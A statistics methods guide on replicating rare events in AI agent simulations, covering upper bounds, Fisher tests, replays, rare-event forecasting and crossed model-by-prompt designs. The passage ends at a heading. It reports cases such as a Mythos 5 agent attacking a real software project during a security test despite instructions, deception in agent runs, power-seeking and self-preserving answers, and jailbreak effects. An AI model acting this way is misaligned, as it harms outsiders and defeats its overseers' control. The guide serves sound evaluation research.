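Researchers seldom predict the striking events they report. Someone reading the same transcript might also have noticed an agent that resigned, formed a secret alliance or refused to speak. Suppose 200 different surprises would each have been worth reporting, and each has a 1% chance of occurring in a run. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

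1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

This particular event was unlikely, but some reportable event was to be expected. A p-value calculated as if someone had predicted this event would not account for the other 199.

The 87% assumes that the surprises are independent. An average of two occur per run whether or not they are independent, but the chance of seeing at least one in a run depends on how much they overlap. If all 200 always occurred in the same runs, that chance would be only 1%, and if they overlapped as little as possible, it would be 100%. The number 200 is only an illustration, since nobody can list everything that would have seemed striking.

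Fresh runs solve the problem if the replicator fixes the rule and the number of runs beforehand and excludes the run that suggested the hypothesis. Suppose a team sees an event in its first run, then makes 19 more and never sees it again. The fresh runs give 0 in 19. Pooling all the runs gives 1 in 20, or 5%, but that estimate could not have been lower however rare the event was, because it includes the run that prompted the test.

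### Estimating the rate from fresh runs

If none of *n* fresh runs contains the event, the 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which a result of zero would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 runs this is 13.9%, so an event that happens in one run out of eight could have been missed. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, here 15%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Both figures put the whole 5% error on the upper side, whereas the two-sided exact interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit for 0 of 20 is 17%.

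| Fresh runs | Upper limit after no events | Rule of three | Exact 95% interval after one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 0.1–24.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 0.05–10.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.03–5.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.01–1.8% |

The same equation gives the number of runs needed for a good chance of seeing the event at least once. If the event has a 1% rate, that chance reaches 95% when 0.99ⁿ falls to 0.05, which takes 299 runs. It takes 29 runs at a 10% rate and 2,995 at a 0.1% rate.

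A replication that doesn't see the event again has to report an upper limit on how often the event occurs. Twenty runs without the event are strong evidence against a claim that agents usually behave this way, but very little evidence against a claim that they occasionally do.

### Comparing two conditions

To claim that a new model or prompt made the event more likely, the replicator needs fresh runs under both conditions. Fisher's exact test can then compare the two. It holds the total number of events fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the conditions at least as unevenly as observed.

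If an event occurs once in 40 runs, with 20 runs in each of two conditions, the only possible splits are 1–0 and 0–1. These are equally uneven, so the two-sided p-value is 1. It would still be 1 with 2,000 runs per condition, so this test can't detect a difference from a single event when the conditions have equal numbers of runs.

With five events in the first condition's 20 runs and none in the second's 20, there are 15,504 ways to choose five runs from the first 20 and 658,008 ways to choose five from all 40, a ratio of 2.36%. Doubling this to include the opposite result, in which all five events fall in the second condition, gives p = 0.047.

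| Events in 20 runs against 20 runs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 against 0 | 0.106 |
| 5 against 0 | 0.047 |
| 6 against 0 | 0.020 |

Five events under one condition and none under the other is the smallest contrast with zero that reaches the usual 5% significance level. Large samples require six events. If the conditions don't differ, each event in a large sample is practically a coin toss between them, so the chance that five events all fall under the same condition is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%. If the event happens in 1% of runs under one condition and never under the other, collecting six events takes an average of 600 runs per condition.

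The test often misses real differences when samples are small. Suppose the old model never produces the event and the new model produces it in a quarter of its runs. Twenty runs of the new model have a 59% chance of containing the five or more events needed for a significant result. If the new model's true rate is 10%, that chance falls to 4%.

### Runs that end early

Two conditions with the same number of runs can still give an event unequal opportunities to occur. Suppose 20 runs with one model last 100 turns each, and the event occurs once in six of them. Another 20 runs with a second model last only 25 turns each, because an agent tends to crash the program, and the event occurs in none of them. Fisher's exact test on the number of runs with the event gives p = 0.020.

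The first model had 2,000 turns in which the event could happen, and the second had 500. If both had the same rate per turn, each event had an 80% chance of occurring in the first model's runs, and the chance that all six occurred there was 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The apparent difference could easily come from the length of the runs.

This calculation assumes that the event is equally likely at every turn. If it happens only after an agent has failed several times, it may have no chance to occur in the first 25 turns. A simpler comparison counts only events within the first 25 turns of every run. This discards data but requires no assumption about how the risk changes over time.

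The reason a run ends also matters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in simulated security challenges. Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, and the researchers warn that its rates of unsanctioned behaviour might have been higher in longer tests. If agents reach that limit because they are trying many unusual approaches, the shortened runs may be the ones in which the event was most likely, and counting turns does not correct for that.

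### Estimates that start from a prior

Bayesian estimates avoid the awkward choice between a rate of 0% and a rate of 100% after one run, but with so little data the result comes mostly from the prior. A beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* acts like *a* earlier runs with the event and *b* without it. After *k* events in *n* runs, the average estimate is

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The table compares three priors: one that treats all rates as equally likely, the Jeffreys prior (another common default, with both parameters at 0.5) and a sceptical prior with an average of 1%.

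| Prior | After 1 event in 1 run | After 0 events in 20 runs | After 3 events in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 67% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 75% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Sceptical (1, 99) | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

After one run, the estimates range from 2% to 75% depending on the prior, so a report that gives only one estimate mainly reflects its author's choice of prior. That choice has little effect after 300 runs.

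A sceptical prior can be reasonable if the event never occurred in hundreds of earlier runs with similar agents. The replicator should then say which of those runs support the prior and show the result under at least one other prior. A prior chosen after the surprising run is as suspect as a hypothesis chosen after it.

### Replaying from just before the event

If the scaffold saved the state of the run, researchers can restart the simulation many times from a point just before the event. Each replay skips the earlier history, so an event that would take hundreds of full runs to see again may appear within a few replays.

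Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the attempted attack on the software project. When an agent's history becomes too long, a process called compaction condenses its earlier work into a summary. The researchers produced such a summary when the Mythos 5 agent was about to submit its malicious code, then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. A separate program simulated the replies to the agent's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

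The researchers also edited the summary to test which information mattered. Up to 16 additions stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the agent continued the attack in every observed sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (exact interval 3% to 31%). Because only the summary changed, this comparison is evidence that the instruction reduced attacks, but only for an agent already at that point.

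The rate in a full run depends on how often agents get there:

P(event) = P(saved state) × P(event | saved state) + P(event by another route).

Anthropic made its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. If 2% of full runs reached a similar point, attacks at the 83% rate would add only about 1.7 percentage points to the overall rate. AISI's count of nine in 43 full runs is not a direct check on the 83%, because it includes any unsanctioned action, whereas the replays measured one particular attack.

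The comparison between models is also conditional, because the other three models continued from a history that Mythos 5 had produced. In a full run, they might never have reached that situation, or they might have reached a similar attack another way. A hundred replays from one state are evidence only about what follows from that state. Replaying states saved from several different runs would support a broader claim.

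Replaying from several points in the same run can show when the event became likely. If it occurs in 5% of replays from turn 40 and 80% of replays from turn 50, something in those ten turns made it more likely, and the replicator can look there for messages or results to vary.

To test the behaviour more widely, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new scenarios. Agents based on Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, and agents based on Opus 5 did so in 1%. Every scenario opened with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so these rates too apply to agents that have already failed. The later Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

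### Forecasting events too rare to observe

Some events are too rare for fresh runs to reveal, but the model's output probabilities may contain information about them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's "elicitation probability", which is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, but it will look safe in an ordinary test. Researchers can calculate this probability from token probabilities if they are looking for one specific text, or estimate it by sampling many replies.

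If a model answers *n* queries once each, and query *i* has elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If 10,000 independent queries each have a 0.05% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 99%. In other cases, a few queries account for most of the risk, and a small test set may not include any of them.

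Jones and colleagues estimate how risky the worst queries in a larger set will be. They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, gives reason to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

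For example, suppose the fitted line puts the riskiest query in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

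The main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried for this task, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

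The direction of the errors matters for safety, and the straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is where forecasts are most needed.

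The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover users who change their approach after seeing the model's answers. Because it relies on ten scores, its results are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. Jones and colleagues checked it only for increases of up to a thousandfold.

A simulation easily violates the first assumption because the agents' actions create later prompts. A replicator could still calculate the probability of the rare action at each prompt in the logs. This can distinguish an agent that was often fairly likely to take the action from one that never was, even if neither took it. Like a replay, this method applies only to situations that the recorded runs reached.

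### Making rare events more common on purpose

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasts of this kind, which predict how risk grows with scale, from direct estimates of one event's probability. Making a direct estimate by plain repetition quickly requires too many samples to be practical. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some queries produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples.

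That paper uses importance sampling instead. Researchers draw replies from a second model that produces the event more often, then reduce the weight of each occurrence to correct for the difference. If a reply has probability *p* under the original model and *q* under the second, its weight is *p*/*q*. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.1% under the original model and 20% under the second, and every reply containing it is 200 times as likely under the second. Each occurrence then has a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. A hundred samples contain about 20 occurrences, so the estimated probability under the original model is 20 × 0.005 / 100, or 0.1%.

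The method can fail if the second model rarely produces some versions of the event, a weakness that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose half of the 0.1% comes from a version that the second model produces only once in 10,000 samples. A batch of 100 samples will miss that version 99% of the time and give an estimate of about 0.05%, half the true value. The results in such a batch will look stable, with no sign of the error. In the other 1% of batches, a single reply with a weight of 5 will push the estimate to about 5%, 50 times the true value.

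Even a precise estimate of a rare event's probability applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of extreme resource consumption in 12 models, and the results varied substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts.

### When one event is enough to act

Evaluators can respond to an attack on real people before completing 299 runs. AISI stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, without waiting to estimate how often such an attack would occur. It then planned tighter network controls and live monitoring.

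Simple arithmetic can justify acting this early. Suppose an event occurred in one of 20 runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.13% to 25%. Suppose also that the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as a safeguard that prevents it. The safeguard is then worthwhile at any rate above 0.1%, which includes the whole interval, so a more precise estimate of the rate would not change the decision.

A claim about the cause needs different evidence. AISI names several contributing factors, including the agent's persistence, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, open internet access and the lack of an instruction against targeting outsiders. Restricting the network limits the damage whichever of these mattered most. Replacing the model helps only if the model was the cause, since a new model given the same misconfigured prompt might do the same thing. Researchers can contain the risk at once,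 then look for the cause in replays and fresh runs that cannot reach the outside world.

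## Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt

Suppose a published study reports that agents deceived their partners in 10% of runs, and another team repeats it with a new model and a revised prompt and finds deception in 60% of runs. The team can't conclude from this that newer models are more deceptive, because it changed the model and the prompt together. The revised prompt alone might have caused the whole rise, or the rise might require both changes.

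### The crossed design

To separate the two causes, the team has to run each model with each prompt. This crossed design has four conditions. In this invented example, each has 100 runs:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 15% | 60% |

The team should re-run the old model with the old prompt instead of using the paper's 10% as the baseline, because the published rate also depends on the original scaffold, endpoint and scoring. If the re-run gave 25%, the new model and prompt together would account for only 35 points of the apparent 50-point increase, and the other 15 would need a different explanation.

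All four conditions should run in the same period and in random order. It is convenient to run them in blocks, with each block containing one run of every condition in a new random order. This spreads any temporary fault across all four conditions. The team can also match the runs in a block by giving them the same starting state.

The four rates give these differences:

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval |
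|---|---|---|
| New model, with the old prompt | 5 | −4 to 14 |
| New model, with the new prompt | 30 | 17 to 43 |
| New prompt, with the old model | 20 | 9 to 31 |
| New prompt, with the new model | 45 | 33 to 57 |
| Interaction | 25 | 9 to 41 |

The interaction is how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Here it is (60 − 30) − (15 − 10) = 25 points. Its standard error, summing over all four rates, is √[Σ*p*(1 − *p*)/100], or 8.2 points. Interactions can be much larger. In the persona test by Ye and colleagues, switching from a paragraph to bullets changed cooperation by 76 points with one model and 1 point with another.

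A model effect that is significant with one prompt but not with the other is not enough to show an interaction. Effects of 9 and 14 points, each with a margin of ±10, would fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, but chance could easily explain the 5-point gap between them. The interaction needs its own test. The model's average effect across the two prompts has a margin of ±8 points, half that of the interaction, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

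### Dividing the 50 points

How much of the 50-point rise is attributed to the model depends on whether the team changes the model or the prompt first. If the team changes the model first, the rate rises from 10% to 15%, then to 60% with the new prompt, so the model accounts for 5 points. If the team changes the prompt first, the rate rises from 10% to 30%, then to 60% with the new model, so the model accounts for 30 points. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in bank forecasting. Replacing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the exact total, but each input's share depends on the order.

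A common remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be changed. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) gives the formula for two causes, a mechanism and its inputs, which correspond closely to a model and its prompt. In the example, the model's share is (5 + 30)/2 = 17.5 points and the prompt's is (20 + 45)/2 = 32.5. Dividing the interaction equally gives the same answer, 5 + 12.5 for the model and 20 + 12.5 for the prompt. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) explains this equivalence for climate simulations.

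This equal division is a convention. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the rules that Shapley values satisfy, including that the shares add up to the total and that causes with equal contributions get equal shares. These are sensible rules for dividing a total, but no experiment could show that half of the interaction belongs to the model, because those 25 points appear only when both changes are present. The 35% attributed to the model therefore depends on the chosen rule as well as the data. Changing the model first would give 10%, and changing it second would give 60%.

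A practical decision usually depends on one comparison. The new model should add about 5 points for a team that plans to keep the old prompt and about 30 for a team that has already adopted the new prompt. If a report gives all four rates, each reader can make the comparison they need.

### Why the interaction depends on the scale

The 25-point interaction is a difference between percentages. Researchers also compare rates as ratios or as odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines an interaction on each of these scales, and they can disagree:

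| Scale | Expected rate for new model and new prompt without an interaction | Estimated interaction | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 35% | +25 points | 9 to 41 | 0.002 |
| Ratio of rates | 45% | ×1.3 | 0.59 to 3.0 | 0.49 |
| Odds | 40% | ×2.2 | 0.78 to 6.2 | 0.13 |

Statisticians usually analyse the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which turns multiplication into addition. On that scale, the interaction is 0.79 (interval −0.24 to 1.83), so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

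The results on the two scales disagree for two reasons. First, a change of one percentage point is a larger change in log-odds when the rate is low. The new model's effect is six times as large with the new prompt as with the old one in points (30 against 5), but less than three times as large in log-odds (1.25 against 0.46). Second, log-odds are imprecise when events are few, because their variance is 1/events + 1/non-events. The condition with the old model and old prompt had only ten deceptive runs, and it accounts for 40% of the total variance. If the true rates were those in the example, detecting the interaction in log-odds with 80% probability would take about 350 runs per condition. The interval also includes a sixfold interaction, so the result is no evidence that the two changes act independently.

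No scale is correct for every purpose. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one scale. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, favours differences for public health, where the number of cases matters, and ratios for a mechanism that works in stages. Researchers who want to know how many more simulation runs will contain deception should likewise use a difference in percentage points. They should choose the scale before seeing the results.

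The direction of an interaction between model and prompt can depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, with and without a jailbreak, a text meant to get round the model's refusals. The jailbreak raised the share of questions answered from 21% to 78% in March and from 5% to 31% in June. The increase was smaller in June in percentage points (26 against 57) but larger as a ratio (6.2 against 3.7). Chen and colleagues call the June version more robust to the attack. It did answer fewer questions when the jailbreak was used, but the effect of the jailbreak itself was smaller only in percentage points.

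If a new model raises the rate with one prompt and lowers it with another, the model and prompt interact on every scale. In one of Chen and colleagues' maths tasks, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% between March and June when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and rose from 27.0% to 32.0% when it did not. The fall is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise could be.

### Adding the scaffold and tools

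New studies often change the scaffold as well. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers and had them rewrite the analysis. With GPT-5.4, the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 75% of cases on the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 91% on the OpenCode scaffold. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. A reader who saw only one of the scaffold results could easily attribute it to GPT-5.4 alone.

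GPT-5.4 used many more tokens on OpenCode, so extra effort may explain its higher scores there. Kohler and colleagues therefore compared runs on the same paper while adjusting for the number of tokens. On their grading scale from 0 to 5, moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode was associated with a gain of 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and a loss of 0.34 for GLM-5, an open-weight model. The better scaffold thus seems to depend on the model. The adjustment is only descriptive because the agents determined their own token use. A causal test would have to set the token budget.

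Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, crossed three scaffolds with five models on a set of assistant tasks. The largest gap was 28 points. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the harder tasks with the simplest scaffold and 84% with one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. (These figures leave out attempts affected by a provider error. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap.)

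The tools differed too, as Starace acknowledges. The simplest scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from the two scaffolds that shared tools (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds, across easy and hard tasks), so its large gap could come from the tools, the structure or both. Separating the two effects would require running the simplest scaffold with the other tools.

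Other comparisons found smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three scaffolds and two models on 50 coding tasks and found differences of at most 8 points, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently models ranked across scaffolds. Its estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another (higher values mean closer agreement), so the size of a scaffold effect on one task does not reliably predict its size on another.

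Adding the scaffold as a third factor doubles the number of conditions to eight and means the changes can be made in six different orders. To reduce the work, the team can first test the new scaffold with the old model and prompt, but this won't show whether the scaffold has a larger effect with the new model. If the claim is about a finished product that always combines one model with one scaffold, the team can treat the pair as a single system and make no claim about either part.

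### Mixed-effects models

Crossed studies often repeat all their conditions in several scenarios. A mixed-effects model, which is a type of hierarchical model, can analyse all the runs together. For a yes-or-no outcome, it might be

log-odds of the event = baseline + model + prompt + model × prompt + scenario.

The model, the prompt and their interaction are fixed effects, because the study compares these particular versions. The scenario is a random effect, meaning that the analysis treats the scenarios as a sample of many possible ones and estimates how much results vary between them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also treats interchangeable paraphrases of a prompt as random. When a study compares an old prompt with a new one, those prompts remain fixed effects.

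Starace fitted a statistical model of this type with and without the interaction between scaffold and language model. Including the interaction improved the fit by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). But the analysis let only overall difficulty vary between questions. If a scaffold reliably helps with some questions and hinders others, repeated attempts at one question are not independent evidence about the scaffold's average effect, and the p-value will be too small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that scaffolds can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. A random slope, which allows an effect to vary between questions or scenarios, deals with this problem.

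A simpler method is to calculate the interaction separately in each scenario and treat each result as one observation. If ten scenarios give an average of 25 points with a standard deviation of 20, the 95% confidence interval is 25 ± 2.26 × 20/√10, or 11 to 39.

When a study uses many models and prompts, researchers can treat both as random effects and estimate how much of the variance comes from each. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each.

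| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated replies | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt mattered about as much as the model for originality but hardly at all for the number of ideas, so each share of the variance applies to only one outcome. The shares also depend on which prompts are selected. Haase and colleagues used prompts ranging from one with spelling mistakes to one that assigned a creative persona, and ten near-identical prompts would have accounted for less of the variance. Each combination of model and prompt needs repeated replies, because with only one reply per combination, no analysis can tell the interaction between model and prompt from random noise. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proves the same for the highest-order interaction in a larger design.

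### Many outcomes

Besides deception, researchers can measure many other outcomes from the same logs, such as payoffs, alliances and message length. Testing 12 outcomes for effects of the model, the prompt and their interaction takes 36 tests. Even if none of these effects exists, an average of 1.8 tests will be significant at the 5% level.

Under the Holm correction, the smallest of 36 p-values must be below 0.05/36, or 0.0014. The interaction in the deception example has a p-value of 0.002, so it would not pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of making even one. It compares the *k*th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k*/36, so a p-value of 0.002 would pass if it were the second smallest. The team can avoid most of this correction by registering one main outcome and one scale beforehand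 and reporting the rest as exploratory.

### Finding the part of the prompt responsible

If the prompt has an effect, the team can test which part matters by starting from the new prompt and restoring one old part at a time, a procedure called ablation. Each version needs its own batch of runs, alongside fresh runs of the unaltered new prompt.

Suppose the new prompt changes both the persona and the goal, and raises the new model's deception rate from 15% to 60%. If deception requires both new parts, restoring either old part brings the rate back to 15%, and the two falls add up to 90 points, twice the actual rise of 45. If either new part is enough by itself, restoring one old part leaves the rate at 60%, so neither new part appears to have an effect. To detect these cases, the team should also start from the old prompt and add the new parts one at a time. With only two parts, these tests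 form a complete crossed design, like the one needed to separate the appeal from the number in the GovSim instructions.

When a prompt has many changed parts, restoring half of them at once can speed up the search for what changed the behaviour. If only one of eight parts is responsible, three rounds are enough to find it, provided each round has enough runs to give a clear result.

xAI used ablation after its chatbot Grok began posting offensive replies on the social network X in July 2025. An update had accidentally added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI attributed the behaviour to three lines, which told Grok to be blunt even if that offended people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. To confirm this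 independently, a researcher would need the rate of offensive replies with each line removed and with all three removed.

An ablation can also show that a change matters little. Kohler and colleagues replaced the prompt that extracts a paper's methods with one that asks for a looser description, and held everything else fixed. Average grades across ten papers fell by about a third of a step, which was within the variation between repeated runs. Without those repeats, the fall could have looked like an effect of the prompt.

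### A change of judge

If a new study also uses a different judge, the model that classifies the transcripts, the measured rate can change even if the agents behave as before. Kohler and colleagues tested this by having two models classify the causes of the same 334 discrepancies between original and reproduced results. GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% of them to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%, a difference of 12 points (95% interval 5.6 to 19.7).

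The gap between the judges ranged from −2 to +18 points depending on which agent had produced the work, so subtracting 12 points from every result would not correct for the new judge. The remedy is to rescore all the transcripts, old and new, using one fixed snapshot as the judge, with a fixed prompt.

A frozen judge can still make more mistakes with one model than with another, for example because the new model writes longer replies. If a judge detects a share *s* of real events and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other runs, it reports a rate of

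*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

when the true rate is *p*. With *p* = 10% and *s* = 90%, a false-alarm rate of 2% gives a reported rate of 10.8%, and a false-alarm rate of 10% gives 18%. The agents would seem to have become more deceptive when only the judge's errors had increased.

The team should have human readers check a random sample of transcripts from every condition, including ones the judge did not flag, without seeing the condition or the judge's label. The readers may also disagree with each other. In the audit by Kohler and colleagues, human readers confirmed that 49 of 53 flagged discrepancies were meaningful, but two people who rated the same 27 cases gave the same verdict on the assigned cause in only 13. If readers cannot apply a category consistently, the team should revise its definition before comparing rates.

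### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In July 2023, the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues set off a public argument about whether ChatGPT was getting worse. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and found that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that would run. Some news reports said ChatGPT was becoming stupider. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, one of the researchers, said it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were improving or declining.

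Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the results showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. They used "capability" to mean what a model can do, which may not show in its response to a particular prompt. Developers often adjust a model's behaviour through further training, but its capabilities come mainly from the first, expensive stage of training.

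The coding result supports their distinction. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. In a revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested the code again. The June version then scored 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The prompt had asked for code only, so the June version followed that instruction less well, but its code was at least as good.

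Parsing failures can also make an earlier model look less capable than it was. In a test where GPT-4 searched Wikipedia for answers, its score rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for a later one. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the scaffold's failure to parse the March version's replies, even when they contained the right answer.

The argument over prime numbers is harder to settle. The first version of the study tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "composite". This change in answers looks like a collapse in ability if the test contains only primes.

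Chen and colleagues then tested 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the March version got most of the composites right, which contradicts the claim that it merely guessed "prime". The results may conflict because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a prime factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. A model that checks only a few small divisors would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

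The later version also crosses model and prompt:

| GPT-4 version | Without a request for step-by-step reasoning | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The June version scored 8.6 points lower than the March version without a request to write out its reasoning, and 32.9 points lower with one. It had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply to the request fell from 638.3 characters to 3.9. Much of the decline therefore came from a change in how the model responded to one instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the steps were missing, but they doubted that the March version's steps were real calculations, since it often listed possible divisors without dividing by them. In a talk that October, they said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability.

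A change in behaviour matters in a simulation study even if the model's capability is intact. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 22.1% in June, so a study using it to simulate respondents would have lost most of its data. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months, but 27% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice and found that 2.8% of answers differed between runs in March and 7.0% in June, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

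### Identical prompts and tuned prompts

Researchers usually revise a prompt until it works with the model they have, so giving the same prompt to a new model favours the old one. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about users, whose carefully developed prompts may stop working after an update.

An identical prompt is suitable for testing what happens when someone replaces the model and changes nothing else, as many companies do. Comparing how the two models behave when each has a suitable prompt requires tuning both prompts with equal effort. The team could allow the same number of revisions and the same working time for each model, tune on one set of scenarios and test on another. Effort is often unequal in practice. Starace notes that METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study and less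 on the others.

When researchers tune a prompt for each model in a simulation study, they should not tune for the outcome they are measuring. If they revise each prompt until the agents cooperate, comparing the models' cooperation rates is pointless. They can instead tune for readable replies and correct answers to questions about the rules, such as what a player earns by defecting alone. A tuned prompt may still affect the outcome by accident, so the report should also include results from giving every model the same prompt.

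### When the old model is gone

If the old model is no longer available and nobody did bridging runs, the team can measure only the bottom row of the first table. It can still conclude that the new prompt raised deception from 15% to 60% with the new model, but it cannot determine what the new prompt would have done with the old model.

The published 10% cannot replace the missing measurement, because comparing it with the new model's 15% under the old prompt mixes the effect of changing the model with the effects of any differences in scaffold, endpoint or scoring. If the original transcripts are still available, rescoring them with the current judge removes any difference in scoring, but not in scaffold or endpoint.

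The missing rate for the old model with the new prompt, *x*, could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the published 10% is accurate, the interaction is 60 − 15 − *x* + 10 = 55 − *x* points, which could be anywhere from −45 to 55. If the team assumes that *x* lies between 10% and 60%, the range narrows to −5 to 45, but the data do not establish those limits. Testing another model from the same period can show whether the new prompt also raises deception there, but the result could be misleading if the prompt's effect differs between models, which is what an interaction means.

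## Examining a published claim: the five worlds of Emergence World

In May 2026, Emergence AI, a New York company that develops autonomous agents, reported on five simulated towns meant to differ only in the language model behind the agents. In one town, the agents passed laws and committed no crimes. In another, they punched, stole and set fires for two weeks, and in two others every agent died.

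### The design and the outcomes

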